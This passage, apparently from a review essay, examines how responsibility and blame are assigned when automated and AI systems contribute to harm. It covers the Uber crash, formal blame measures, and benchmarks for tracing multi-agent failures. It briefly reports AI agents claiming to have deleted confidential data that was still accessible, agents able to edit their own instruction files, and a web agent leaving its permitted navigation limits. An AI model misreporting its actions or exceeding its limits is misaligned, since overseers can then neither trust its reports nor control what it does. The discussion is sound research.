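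Uber had removed several other protections. Because of possible radar interference, it had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking, which might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. About five months earlier, it had cut the staff in each car from two to one. Supervisors rarely looked at the camera recordings, which could have shown them drivers using their phones. The company had no safety division or corporate safety plan.

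The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, Uber's poor oversight of its drivers, Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk, and Arizona's weak regulation as contributing factors. By law the agency does not assign blame, so its finding of probable cause does not mean that Vasquez was more at fault than Uber.

Prosecutors did have to consider fault. The Yavapai County Attorney (2019) decided on charges because the local prosecutor's office had previously worked with Uber. The office found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" (Wamsley, *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*). Uber settled with Herzberg's family and had to stop testing in Arizona. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge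 sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who had only limited control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation.

Elish argues that this is more than finding a scapegoat, because the way organisations define a system can make the human its only possible point of failure. Under US certification rules, for example, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails, the official record contains a human error and no machine error, even if few pilots could have coped.

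Moral crumple zones do not arise after every accident. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the blame went to its manufacturer. Elish points out that the harm became public only after months of inquiry, and that the technicians could not have known the machine had malfunctioned. In Tempe, by contrast, video of the safety driver looking down was on television within days, and the police chief soon said that Uber was probably not at fault.

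Elish wrote before the NTSB finished its investigation, whose findings make Vasquez an imperfect example. She had a real chance to prevent the death. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* asks whether it is reasonable to expect a backup driver to respond instantly, but Vasquez would not have needed to if she had been watching. Anyone's attention can drift on an uneventful road, but she chose to stream a show. It therefore seems right to blame her.

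The safety driver's job was still harder than the prosecutor suggested when telling the judge that she had "one job". At full braking the car needed about 2.1 seconds to stop, and the software recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. A safety driver therefore had to spot hazards before the software did, shift after shift, in cars that had already driven that route about 50,000 times. The NTSB found that people are very poor at this kind of monitoring, and that Uber had no effective measures to address this.

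The concept of a moral crumple zone combines two complaints, that the human is wrongly blamed and that everyone else is wrongly let off. In Tempe, only the second is convincing. Vasquez's distraction did not make Uber's decisions any less careless, and the changes Uber made afterwards show how much it could have done before the crash. It put a second person back in each car, installed cameras that alert supervisors when a driver looks away, and kept the Volvo's emergency braking on.

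If a competent nurse could easily have missed the heart attack, the nurse fits Elish's description better. He wasn't neglecting his work, and the people who could have warned him did not. Yet on the night of the death, the hospital's records would show that he accepted the ranking, and nobody outside the developer would know about the flaw.

### Measuring the human share

Douer and Meyer propose a way to measure how much a human actually contributes. They ask how uncertain we would still be about the human's choices if we already knew what the system recommended. When the human makes the final decision, the formula is

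Responsibility = H(X | Y) / H(X)

where X is the human's choice, Y is the system's recommendation and H is entropy, the measure of randomness, here in bits. H(X) is our uncertainty about the choice before we see the recommendation, and H(X | Y) is what remains after we see it.

Suppose the triage system marks half the patients "urgent" and half "can wait", and the nurse follows 95% of the recommendations of each kind. He also calls half the patients urgent, so H(X) is 1 bit. The remaining uncertainty is

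H(X | Y) = −(0.95 × log₂ 0.95 + 0.05 × log₂ 0.05) ≈ 0.29

and his score is 0.29 divided by 1, or 0.29.

| How often the nurse follows the recommendation | Score |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 0.08 |
| 95% | 0.29 |
| 80% | 0.72 |
| 50%, by tossing a coin | 1 |
| 5% | 0.29 |

The measure captures how independent a person's choices are of the system's output, not the person's care or skill. Someone who decides by tossing a coin gets the highest possible score because the coin has nothing to do with the output. A nurse who examines every patient carefully and always agrees with the software scores 0, the same as one who clicks "accept" without looking. The measure is also a poor guide to blame for neglect. If a safety driver never intervenes, the automation determines everything the car does, and her score is 0 whether or not she is watching the road.

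The score also depends on the mix of recommendations. If the system marks only 10% of patients urgent and the nurse still follows 95% of both urgent and non-urgent recommendations, his score rises to about 0.49. He is no more independent than before, but his choices are easier to guess without seeing the recommendations, so the same uncertainty that remains after seeing them is a larger share of the total.

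Douer and Meyer intend their measure to describe average causal responsibility over many decisions, so it can't show how much the nurse contributed to one death. It is more useful for checking an organisation's claim that humans are in control. They applied it to a simplified weapon system in which a human makes the final decision on every target. If the machine is more than twice as good as the human at telling targets from other objects, and is set up to reflect the human's preferences about outcomes, a perfectly rational human scores below 0.2. In their model it makes no difference whether the human must approve each attack or can only veto it, because the human has the same information and choice either way. The model ignores time pressure, which matters a great deal when the human has only one second to veto an attack.

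### When people rely on a system too little

Real people are not perfectly rational, so *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) tested the predictions on 60 students. The students played factory inspectors, deciding from a rectangle's length whether an item was defective. A red or green light showed a classification system's result. For half the students, defective and intact items were so close in length that they were hard to tell apart. Each student made 100 decisions with a system that was right 87% of the time and 100 with one that was right 69% of the time.

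| Student's own accuracy | System's accuracy | Predicted human share | Measured human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 69% | 77% |
| Low | High | 12% | 46% |
| High | Low | 87% | 85% |
| High | High | 47% | 60% |

The predictions were roughly right except for weak students with a strong system. These students should have relied almost entirely on the system's light, but they kept using their own judgment and did worse than if they had copied the light.

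This is the opposite of complacency, and the conditions may explain why. The students had 30 seconds for each item and no other tasks, and a message told them after every decision whether they had been correct. The better system was wrong about once in eight items, so they often saw it fail. A triage nurse, by contrast, has several patients waiting and may never learn what happened to the ones he ranked low.

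The experiment also shows that a larger human share is not always an improvement, since the hospital could raise the nurse's score by buying worse software. Douer and Meyer conclude that people contribute significantly only when they add something the system lacks, such as an independent source of information. The nurse has one, because he can see that a patient is grey and sweating, while the software has only her symptoms and vital signs. If he had to record his own estimate of urgency before the ranking appeared, he would be more likely to use what he saw, and the hospital could tell whether he had agreed with the software or copied it.

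## Calculating degrees of responsibility and blame

Researchers mostly use structural causal models to measure responsibility for a single death, which Douer and Meyer's score can't do. A structural causal model lists the relevant variables and gives equations for how they affect one another.

### Structural causal models

A simple model of the hospital case has four variables, each of which is 1 for yes or 0 for no. *Warning* is whether the developer warned its customers, *Test* is whether the hospital tested the system and acted on what it found, *Check* is whether the nurse assessed the patient for himself, and *Survives* is whether she lived. If any one of these safeguards would have saved her, the equation is

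Survives = max(Warning, Test, Check)

where max means the largest of the three values. On the night she died, all three were 0.

To find out what would have happened if the developer had sent a warning, we set Warning to 1, leave the other equations alone and recalculate, and Survives becomes 1. The equation works in only one direction, as Halpern (2014) explains in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*. The woman would also have lived if a cardiologist had walked through the waiting room and noticed her, but the developer would still not have sent a warning.

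The same events can fit different equations. In Halpern's example, a forest fire follows a lightning strike and a dropped match. If the forest is dry, either one is enough, but if the wood is wet, it takes both to start the fire. So before we can calculate responsibility or blame in the hospital case, we need to know how the safeguards combine as well as who failed to use them.

### Degrees of responsibility

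Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, use these models to give each party a score between 0 and 1. A party's act is decisive if changing it alone would have changed the outcome. If it is not decisive, we look for the fewest other changes that would make it so, and call that number k. The score is

Degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

An act that did not help to cause the outcome scores 0.

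If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each of the six winning voters is decisive, so k is 0 and each scores 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other people would have to switch sides before any one vote mattered, so each voter scores 1/6. The imagined changes must not alter the outcome until the voter's own choice changes too. The five switches meet this condition because the candidate still wins 6–5.

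The scores in the hospital case depend on how many safeguards the patient needed.

| Safeguards needed to save her | k for each party | Each party's score | Sum of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Any two | 1 | 1/2 | 1.5 |
| All three | 2 | 1/3 | 1 |

The middle row is the responsibility void, in which no party alone could have saved her. Each party still scores 1/2, because its action would have saved her if one of the others had also acted.

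The scores need not add up to 1, so they are not shares of damages. *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* (Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2013) defends this by citing the philosopher Michael Zimmerman's point that several people can each be fully responsible for an outcome, because "fully" doesn't mean "solely".

Low scores for a good outcome can indicate useful redundancy. Suppose all three safeguards had worked and any one would have been enough. Each would then score 1/3 for the patient's survival, because the other two would have to fail before it became decisive. Chockler and Halpern suggest using the measure this way to check how well a system tolerates faults. A component scores 1 for a success if its failure alone would have prevented that success.

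The exact formula is partly a matter of choice. Halpern calls it naive and mentions 1/2ᵏ as an alternative, which would lower the scores in the bottom row from 1/3 to 1/4. No fact about the hospital could establish which figure is correct, so the order of the scores is more meaningful than their size.

A more serious limitation is that the developer, who knew about the flaw, and the nurse, who didn't, get the same score in every row. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and knowledge at this stage and deal with knowledge separately.

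### Degrees of blame

Ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. One has live bullets and the rest have blanks, but none of them knows who has the live bullets. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death, and the others have 0. Chockler and Halpern give each marksman a degree of blame of 1/10, because as far as each one knew, he had a one-in-ten chance of killing the prisoner.

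A party's degree of blame is the degree of responsibility it should have expected before acting. To calculate it, we multiply the party's degree of responsibility in each situation it considered possible by the probability of that situation, then add up the results.

Suppose the developer is 80% sure that the hospital will test the triage system, and certain that the nurse will follow the ranking.

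| What the developer expects | Probability | Its score if any one safeguard is enough | Its score if she needs two |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital tests | 0.8 | 0, because she survives | 1 |
| The hospital doesn't test | 0.2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| **Degree of blame** | | **0.2** | **0.9** |

If one safeguard is enough to protect the patient, the developer's trust in the hospital lowers the developer's blame, because the developer expects its warning to be unnecessary. If the patient needs both safeguards, the same trust raises the developer's blame, because the hospital's test would achieve nothing without the warning.

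A score of 0.2 seems too low for a company that knew about a dangerous flaw and said nothing. Part of the problem is the 80% estimate of how often hospitals test. Chockler and Halpern discuss a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing that it can kill people with high blood pressure. His degree of blame is 0 given what he believed, but a lawyer could argue that he should have read the literature and checked the patient's blood pressure. Given the beliefs he would then have had, his degree of blame is high. Likewise, the developer could have found out how often hospitals test. Using the 61% figure for local accuracy checks from *Moving beyond the benchmarks* raises the developer's blame to 0.39. It should probably be higher still, because a check of overall accuracy can easily miss a flaw that affects only unusual patients.

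The calculation also covers only one hospital. If the developer sold the system to 20 hospitals and thought each had an independent 80% chance of testing it, the chance that at least one would not is

1 − 0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.99

So the developer should have been almost certain that its silence would leave some patients without protection, even though it trusted each hospital individually.

Relying on others can still be a good excuse. If the developer had told the hospital what to test for and had seen the results, it could reasonably have left the rest to the hospital. But it withheld the information that would have given the hospital a reason to test. The 0.2 correctly measures how likely the developer thought its silence was to be decisive for one patient, but it is a poor measure of how badly the developer behaved.

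The nurse's degree of blame depends just as much on whose beliefs we use. If he thought there was a 2% chance that accepting the ranking would lead to the woman's death, his degree of blame is 0.02. If we instead use the beliefs of a competent nurse, who would have put the chance at 30%, it is 0.3, but that estimate has to come from outside the formula.

### Raised risk and the cost of avoiding it

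Neither of these scores accounts for how hard it would have been to act differently. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) gives the example of Bob, who could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. Whether Tom died depended entirely on whether Bob acted, but we don't usually blame people for refusing to sacrifice their lives.

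Their formula compares what someone did with an alternative. It multiplies the increase in the probability of harm by a discount for the alternative's cost:

Blameworthiness = [P(harm, given the act) − P(harm, given the alternative)] × (N − extra cost of the alternative) / N

The score is 0 if the alternative would have been no safer, and it is not reduced for cost if the alternative would have cost no more. N is a number larger than any of the costs. The larger N is, the less the costs affect the score. We calculate the score for every alternative and take the highest.

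Suppose the hospital's managers should have realised that using the system without testing it carried a 30% chance of contributing to a death that year. They had two alternatives.

| Alternative | Chance of a death | Extra cost | Score if N is £400,000 | Score if N is £4 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test the system first | 10% | £20,000 | 0.20 × 0.95 = 0.19 | 0.20 × 0.995 ≈ 0.20 |
| Employ nurses to recheck every ranking | 5% | £200,000 | 0.25 × 0.50 ≈ 0.13 | 0.25 × 0.95 ≈ 0.24 |

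With the smaller N, the hospital's blameworthiness is 0.19, and the test is the alternative that determines the score. With the larger N, it is 0.24, and the hospital is at fault mainly for not employing more nurses. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that the discount is somewhat subjective and expect N to vary with the situation. In a dispute, the hospital would argue for a smaller N than the family would.

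As with degrees of blame, the probabilities need not be the ones the person had in mind. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would not let a drunk driver rely on his own belief that he was unlikely to hit anyone.

They treat intention separately. Roughly, someone intends an outcome if she would have acted differently had her act not affected that outcome. The developer kept quiet to protect its sales, and would probably have done so even if its silence had no effect on patients. It therefore intended to protect its sales but did not intend anyone to die.

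*Deep Tractable Probabilistic Models for Moral Responsibility* (Hammond and Belle, 2018) presents software that learns the probabilities from records of past decisions and then applies this formula. Hammond and Belle tested it on artificial data about lung cancer, where a false alarm in a test can lead doctors to choose the wrong treatment. Relying on a CT scan alone scored 0.013, and relying on a more invasive but more specific test scored 0, so the software put the two choices in the right order. But Hammond and Belle say it would be very hard to measure whether such scores are correct, and perhaps impossible without a large survey of opinion.

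Hammond and Belle's software can also estimate how much people value different results, by assuming that people more often choose what they value more. In data from a management game with more than 1,000 players, they found no obvious sign that players favoured the strategies that left them happiest. The assumption would be risky in medicine too. If most hospitals skipped local testing, the software might infer that skipping it was a good idea.

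### When everyone expects the others to fail

Suppose a group of fishermen will exhaust the fish unless nearly all of them hold back. If each fisherman expects the others to overfish, he will also expect his restraint to make little difference, so Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula gives him a low degree of blameworthiness. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find this disconcerting because the fishermen could have saved the fish together, and as a group their blameworthiness is close to 1.

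The hospital example has the same problem if the patient needed two safeguards. If the developer was certain that the hospital and the nurse would both fail, its blameworthiness is 0, because it believed that its warning would not lower the chance of a death. The hospital and the nurse would also score 0 if each was certain that the other two parties would fail. Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame is more sensible here, since it gives each party 1/2 under the same beliefs.

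Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, finds it unacceptable that nobody would be responsible in such a case, and proposes amended conditions. The person's act must have caused the outcome, as determined by a refined version of the NESS test. The person must also have believed that they could have done something else that would have made the outcome less likely. When no alternative would have made it less likely, they are still responsible if they could have lowered the chance of causing it themselves. For example, a member of a firing squad who is sure the other nine will shoot can't save the prisoner, but he can avoid being one of the people who kill him.

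The order of these requirements matters. Beckers describes two assassins whose switches control a bomb. The second assassin thinks there is a 60% chance that the first will turn his switch on, which would set off the bomb. Because of the wiring, if the second turns on his own switch, he makes the explosion certain but lowers the chance that his choice causes it from 60% to 40%. If the only requirement were to avoid causing harm, turning on the switch would be the better choice. Beckers therefore puts reducing the chance of the harm first.

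Beckers's degree of responsibility is a weighted sum:

Degree = increase in the chance of the harm + α × increase in the chance of causing it

Beckers doesn't fix the weight α. If we set it at 0.5, the cynical developer scores 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. In the case where one safeguard is enough, the developer that is 80% sure the hospital will test gets 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.3. The weighted term closes the loophole for cynics, but a developer can still reduce its score a great deal by trusting others.

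Beckers wants a definition of responsibility that applies to AI systems and that they could use to make decisions. Beckers therefore assumes that a system controls whatever it does when its program runs correctly. Philosophers usually mean much more than this by control, and Beckers treats responsibility in this sense as weaker than blame. So a score of 0.5 for a patient's fall would not show that the bed-finding agent deserved blame.

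### Dividing a group's blame

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, is a way to divide a total among the members of a group. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019) use it in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* to divide a group's blameworthiness among its members.

Suppose the developer's warning alone would have saved the patient, but without it she needed both the hospital's test and the nurse's check. Leaving costs aside, we imagine the three parties correcting their failures one at a time, and note whose correction saves her in each of the six possible orders.

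| Order of corrections | Whose correction saves her |
|---|---|
| Developer, hospital, nurse | Developer |
| Developer, nurse, hospital | Developer |
| Hospital, developer, nurse | Developer |
| Nurse, developer, hospital | Developer |
| Hospital, nurse, developer | Nurse |
| Nurse, hospital, developer | Hospital |

The developer makes the difference in four of the six orders, so its share is 4/6, and the hospital and the nurse get 1/6 each. Chockler and Halpern's measure ranks the parties the same way but gives them scores of 1, 1/2 and 1/2.

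Because Shapley shares add up to the group's total, they are better suited to dividing damages. They would divide a loss of £300,000 into £200,000, £50,000 and £50,000. But this calculation uses only the facts about who could have saved her, so a developer that hid the flaw would pay no more than one that never knew of it. We could use probabilities instead, but a single set for the whole group would not reflect how much more the developer knew than the nurse. Friedenberg and Halpern also cite an argument by Cooper that we can't always divide a group's responsibility among its members.

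Qi and colleagues object that the Shapley value can put more blame on whoever contributes more to a task. They tested their own rule, which is for systems that flag uncertain cases, on a collection of 5,863 chest X-rays. A weak neural network served as the AI, and a stronger one stood in for the doctor.

| Kind of error | Number | Who is responsible under their rule |
|---|---|---|
| The "doctor" would have avoided it | 73 | The AI and whoever designed the flagging |
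| The "doctor" would have made it too, and the AI didn't flag it | 83 | The AI and whoever designed the flagging |
| The "doctor" would have made it too, and the AI flagged it | 2 | The "doctor" |

The rule assigns 156 of the 158 errors to the AI and the designers. In 83 of them, flagging the case would have changed nothing, because the stronger network would also have got it wrong. Qi and colleagues justify assigning these errors the same way on the ground that an AI system should ask for help when help might be useful. Under Chockler and Halpern's measure, the failure to flag would score 1 for each of the other 73 errors but only 1/2 for each of the 83, because the doctor's judgment would also have to change to avoid the error. That seems the better description of what the failure to flag contributed, though the numbers don't measure how doctors perform, since no real doctors took part.

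Qi and colleagues' overall score is less convincing. In a second study, GPT-4 replaced one of two people grading school essays. The combined grades agreed with the official ones at a level of 0.478, where 1 is perfect agreement, and they report a blameworthiness of 1 − 0.478 = 0.522. By their own definition, they should have compared the combined grades with those from two people working without AI, who also disagree with each other.

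In all of these examples, each party makes one choice. Over a night, however, the bed-finding agent might send forty messages, while ward staff answer some and ignore others. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) extends Chockler and Halpern's measure to cases where several agents act over many steps and each sees only part of the situation. A cause can then consist of several actions, so an agent's score should also depend on how many of them were its own. For example, if preventing an unsafe discharge would have required changing three of the agent's messages and one approval by the manager, the agent contributed more to the discharge than the manager did.

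Such calculations are difficult because changing an early message may also change the replies and everything that follows, and because the number of combinations to consider grows quickly. Chockler and Halpern prove that finding the exact score is computationally hard in general, although it takes seconds in a model with only three safeguards.

### How well the scores match people's judgments

In *Spreading the blame*, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2010) tested Chockler and Halpern's measure with a computer game. Sixty-nine people each joined a team with three computer players and had 12 seconds to count the triangles in a complicated drawing. After each of ten rounds, they rated every player's responsibility for the team's win or loss from 0 to 10.

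The rules for winning differed between groups of participants. For one group, the team lost if the players' errors added up to more than six. For another, it lost if any player was off by more than two. For the last group, it won only if at least one player was exactly right.

Gerstenberg and Lagnado compared the measure with two simpler ones. One assigns responsibility in proportion to each player's error, and the other gives full responsibility to decisive players and none to anyone else. The table shows the results of all three for a round that the team lost because at least one player was wrong by more than two.

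| Player | Error | In proportion to error | Only if decisive | Chockler and Halpern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 4 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| Toby | 3 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Mark | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Kathy | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

John and Toby each made an error large enough to lose the round by itself, so neither was decisive, and the second measure assigns no blame to anyone. Chockler and Halpern's measure gives each of them 1/2, or 5 out of 10.

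This measure matched people's ratings best. Its median correlation with them was 0.61, compared with 0.46 for decisiveness alone and 0.42 for the size of the error. It was also the best fit for 52 of the 69 participants. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, prefers it to rival models partly because of this result. However, a correlation of 0.61 leaves much of the variation unexplained. People also gave more blame for larger errors when the size made no difference to the result, so John tended to get more blame than Toby.

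*Finding fault* (Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado, 2012) used games in which players had different roles to rule out a simpler explanation, that people split a fixed amount of blame among everyone who failed. In one game, the team needed both C and D to succeed, and at least one of A and B. People blamed A more when only C had succeeded than when only B had, although three players failed in both cases. Chockler and Halpern's measure predicts this because A is closer to being decisive when C succeeds, while B's success means the team no longer needs A.

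But when all four players failed, people blamed C and D more than A and B. The measure scores all four equally, because each would need two other changes to become decisive. Zultan and colleagues explained the difference in blame by counting the ways a player could become decisive. A has only one way, while C has more than one.

The measure failed more badly in an experiment by Lagnado and colleagues, in which 40 people judged teams in a game show. When all four members of a team failed, the measure gives each a score of 1 if one success would have been enough, and 1/4 if the team needed everyone to succeed. But people blamed a player more when the team had needed everyone. Lagnado and colleagues conclude that people also consider how important a player seemed before the game began. When the researchers held that importance constant, people blamed decisive players more. *Making a positive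 difference* (Gerstenberg, Lagnado and Zultan, 2023) finds that judgments of a member's importance are closely linked to thinking about who would be responsible.

If people judge hospitals in the same way, they will be harshest when the patient needed all three safeguards, which is when the measure gives each party its lowest score. The measure could still be right about who deserves blame, since people's intuitions can be mistaken. The games also had no equivalent of the developer's secret, because every player had the same aims and information.

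### Who draws the model

The person who builds the model can change the responsibility scores without disputing any facts. Suppose two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first. If the model records only who threw, each child scores 1/2 for breaking the bottle. If it also records whose rock hit, Suzy scores 1 and Billy 0.

In the hospital case, the scores depend on whether a warning would have led the hospital to run its test. Suppose the patient needed two safeguards. If the test had nothing to do with the warning, each party scores 1/2. If the hospital would have tested the system once warned, the developer's warning would have led to both safeguards, so the developer scores 1 and the others still score 1/2. The family's lawyer would include this connection in the model, and the developer's lawyer would leave it out. Halpern considers it an advantage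 that the method shifts the argument to which model better represents the world. This is a fair point, because the lawyers could then look for evidence of how the hospital had responded to earlier warnings.

An organisation can also lower its employees' scores by spreading a decision among more of them. Suppose any one safeguard would have saved the patient, but the developer could issue a warning only if ten managers approved it, and all ten refused. Each manager would have been decisive only if the other nine had agreed, so each scores 1/10, while the company still scores 1. Anyone using the measure should therefore also calculate the company's score and ask who required ten signatures.

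The result also depends on which alternatives the model allows. Halpern describes two voters who control blocks of eight and three votes and both support the winner. If they can't split their blocks, the voter with eight votes scores 1 and the voter with three scores 0. If they can, the voter with three scores 1/2, because three votes would be decisive if the other block split evenly. Similarly, a model in which the nurse can only accept or reject a ranking leaves out the option of asking a doctor for a second opinion.

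Finally, the model has to reflect what each party was supposed to do. Halpern imagines a patient, Billy, who stays ill because his doctor doesn't treat him. Ninety-nine other doctors could also have cured him and didn't treat him, but we don't regard them as causes of his illness. Halpern solves this by considering only imagined situations that are at least as normal as what actually happened. Doctors normally treat their own patients but not other doctors' patients, so only Billy's doctor counts as a cause.

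What counts as normal can depend on how often something happens and on morality, law and contracts. For example, a seat belt that breaks in a crash may count as a cause of a death if it fell below the legal standard, but not if it met the standard and the crash was exceptionally violent. Halpern admits that this gives whoever builds the model a lot of freedom, because a suitable choice of what is normal can rule out almost any cause.

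The hospital's score could therefore depend on its contract with the developer. If the contract required the hospital to test the system on its own patients, skipping the test departed from the norm, and the hospital scores 1 in the case where any one safeguard would have been enough. If the contract left all testing to the developer, a model that treats the contract as the norm could give the hospital 0, even though testing by the hospital would still have saved the patient.

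## Records and the tracing of failures

Whether the nurse deserves blame depends partly on what his screen showed and how many patients were waiting. What the hospital did with earlier warnings determines whether a warning would have led it to run its test. The two sides can dispute these facts indefinitely unless somebody recorded them. The system's log will cover only some of them.

### What an investigator would need

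The table lists the records an investigator would want after the death in the waiting room, or after the bed-finding agent pressed a ward to send a patient home and she fell.

| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Model version and settings | Whether the hospital was running the system that the developer had tested |
| Instructions | What the hospital told the agent to do and not to do |
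| Inputs | Whether the symptoms or notes that mattered ever reached the system |
| Outputs, as staff saw them | What the nurse had in front of him |
| Tool calls and their results | What the agent did, which may differ from what it reported |
| Approvals and overrides, with times | Whether anyone could have stepped in, and how often staff did |
| Test reports, warnings and purchasing decisions | Who knew about the flaw or could have known |

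The last row matters most for judging the developer, and it comes from emails and minutes, not from a software log.

Inputs can help trace a failure, but they are easy to overlook. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failed runs of AI agents and used language models to look for the step where each one went wrong. Their main method picked the same step as experts in 30% of runs with the full record, and in 17% without the inputs and the description of the system.

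An agent's own reports are poor evidence of what it did. In experiments by Shapira and colleagues, agents sometimes reported that they had deleted confidential information when it was still accessible. To find out whether the bed-finding agent reserved a bed, an investigator should look at the booking system. The agents in the experiments could also edit the files that contained their own instructions, so a later copy of the instructions may differ from the version the agent had when the harm happened. The hospital would need to save each version somewhere the agent can't change it.

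### Turning records into shares of responsibility

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, propose calculating responsibility from a provenance record, a stored trace of which component, instruction or person produced each step. Their proposal works roughly as follows:

1. Before the system goes live, the parties document which components depend on which, and who developed, deployed or maintains each one.
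2. While it runs, software converts every step into a standard entry: what the agent observed, what it did, which tool it used, with what arguments and with what result.
3. For a given harm, investigators estimate each party's causal contribution. This is the probability of the harm as things went, minus its probability if that party's decisions had been neutralised.
4. They ask whether a reasonably informed actor in that party's role would have foreseen the harm. A party that did not foresee it because it kept poor documentation gets no credit for its ignorance.
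5. They enter the results in a table with a cell for every combination of party, harm and dimension. The eight dimensions are law, morality, standards, regulation, ethics, values, practice and professionalism.

Parties that could have foreseen the harm bear responsibility in proportion to their causal contribution, and other parties bear none. Any remainder goes to institutions that could have closed the gap, for instance by setting standards or monitoring, so that the shares add up to 1.

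Suppose the woman's actual chance of dying was 90%, and that it would have been 30% if the developer had sent a warning, and 60% if either the hospital had tested the system or the nurse had checked her himself. The contributions are then 0.6 for the developer and 0.3 each for the hospital and the nurse. If the nurse could not have foreseen the danger and no responsibility is left over for institutions, the developer gets two thirds of the responsibility and the hospital one third. If he could have foreseen it, the developer gets 50%, and the hospital and the nurse get 25% each. The nurse's share therefore depends on a yes-or-no judgment about what he could have foreseen, for which the log can provide evidence but not a final answer.

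The formula fails when the patient needed two of the three safeguards to work and all three failed. Correcting any one party's failure would not have saved her, so the formula sets every party's contribution to zero and assigns all responsibility to institutions, even though the developer hid the flaw. Chockler and Halpern's measure avoids this because it also covers what would have happened if another party had acted.

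Matching components to parties also takes judgment. The developer built the triage model and the hospital deployed it, so the first step assigns the model to both. Hu and colleagues illustrate the matching with an agent that browses websites. A monitor flagged runs in which the agent typed a badly aimed search query or left for an outside search engine. They trace the query to whoever wrote the agent's search skill, for not limiting what it could look up, and the departure to the platform operator, for not enforcing limits on navigation. Both readings are plausible, but the monitor had only learned which behaviour tends to come shortly before a failure. The behaviour it rated riskiest was returning to the homepage early in the task, which doesn't implicate any particular party.

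### Where the weights come from

Hu and colleagues calculate one score per party by multiplying each dimension's entry by a weight and adding the results. The table shows this calculation for the hospital case, using two dimensions and invented entries.

| Party | Standards | Professionalism | Score if standards weigh 0.7 | Score if professionalism weighs 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
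| Hospital | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| Nurse | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.17 |

With the same evidence, the developer is most responsible under one set of weights and the hospital under the other. Letting the weights change the shares also conflicts with the rule that shares are proportional to causal contribution.

Hu and colleagues leave the choice of weights to "domain-specific governance" and say that how to set them is an open question. They require the parties to record the weights before deployment, which would at least stop the developer from arguing after the death for weights that favor it. However, the developer and the hospital would probably settle the weights in their contract, without consulting the nurses or patients. The proposal is more convincing as a list of what to record than as a way to calculate who is responsible.

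### Finding the faulty agent and step

Other researchers ask more narrowly which agent made the decisive mistake and at which step. The 2025 benchmark Who&When turned this into a standard test. It contains 184 failed runs by teams of language-model agents, 58 from a hand-built team and 126 from teams assembled by software. In each run, experts marked the earliest step where a correction would have made the run succeed, and the agent that took that step.

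The first methods gave a language model the log, and they often identified the agent but rarely the step. According to figures compiled in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), picking a step at random found the right one 19% of the time on the software-assembled teams, slightly more often than any of the three original methods.

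Newer methods trace how information passed from step to step. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of agents that was asked how many films appear in two rankings. One agent retrieved a ranking correctly at step 12. At step 16 another agent compared the two lists but overlooked the film *Demon Slayer*, and at step 19 the team answered five instead of six. The method correctly traces the wrong answer to step 16.

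| Method | Failed runs | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model reads the whole log at once | Who&When, hand-built team | 48% | 5% |
| Model reads the whole log at once | Who&When, software-assembled teams | 60% | 16% |
| Liao and colleagues | Who&When, hand-built team | 74% | 33% |
| Liao and colleagues | Who&When, software-assembled teams | 67% | 50% |
| Deng and colleagues | Who&When, all | 72% | 53% |
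| Deng and colleagues | 300 text runs from Who&When Pro | 85% | 80% |

The last row uses a newer benchmark, *Who&When Pro*, which contains 12,326 failed runs. Each one replays the start of a successful run and then has an error injected, so the error's location is known. However, injected errors can leave traces that natural ones don't.

Xu and Gao (2026) found such traces in *Auditing Failure Attribution*. In one of the systems in Who&When Pro, the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the injected error in 310 of 311 runs. Picking the last step with reasoning would therefore find the error 99.7% of the time, without any need to read the text. Models that Xu and Gao trained on these runs scored almost 100%, but lost between 31 and 99 percentage points when the steps after the error also included reasoning. Untrained models lost at most 9 points. Deng and colleagues did not train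 their method on the answers, so it probably doesn't depend much on this flaw. An investigator should still expect results closer to 53% than to 80% on failures that occur naturally.

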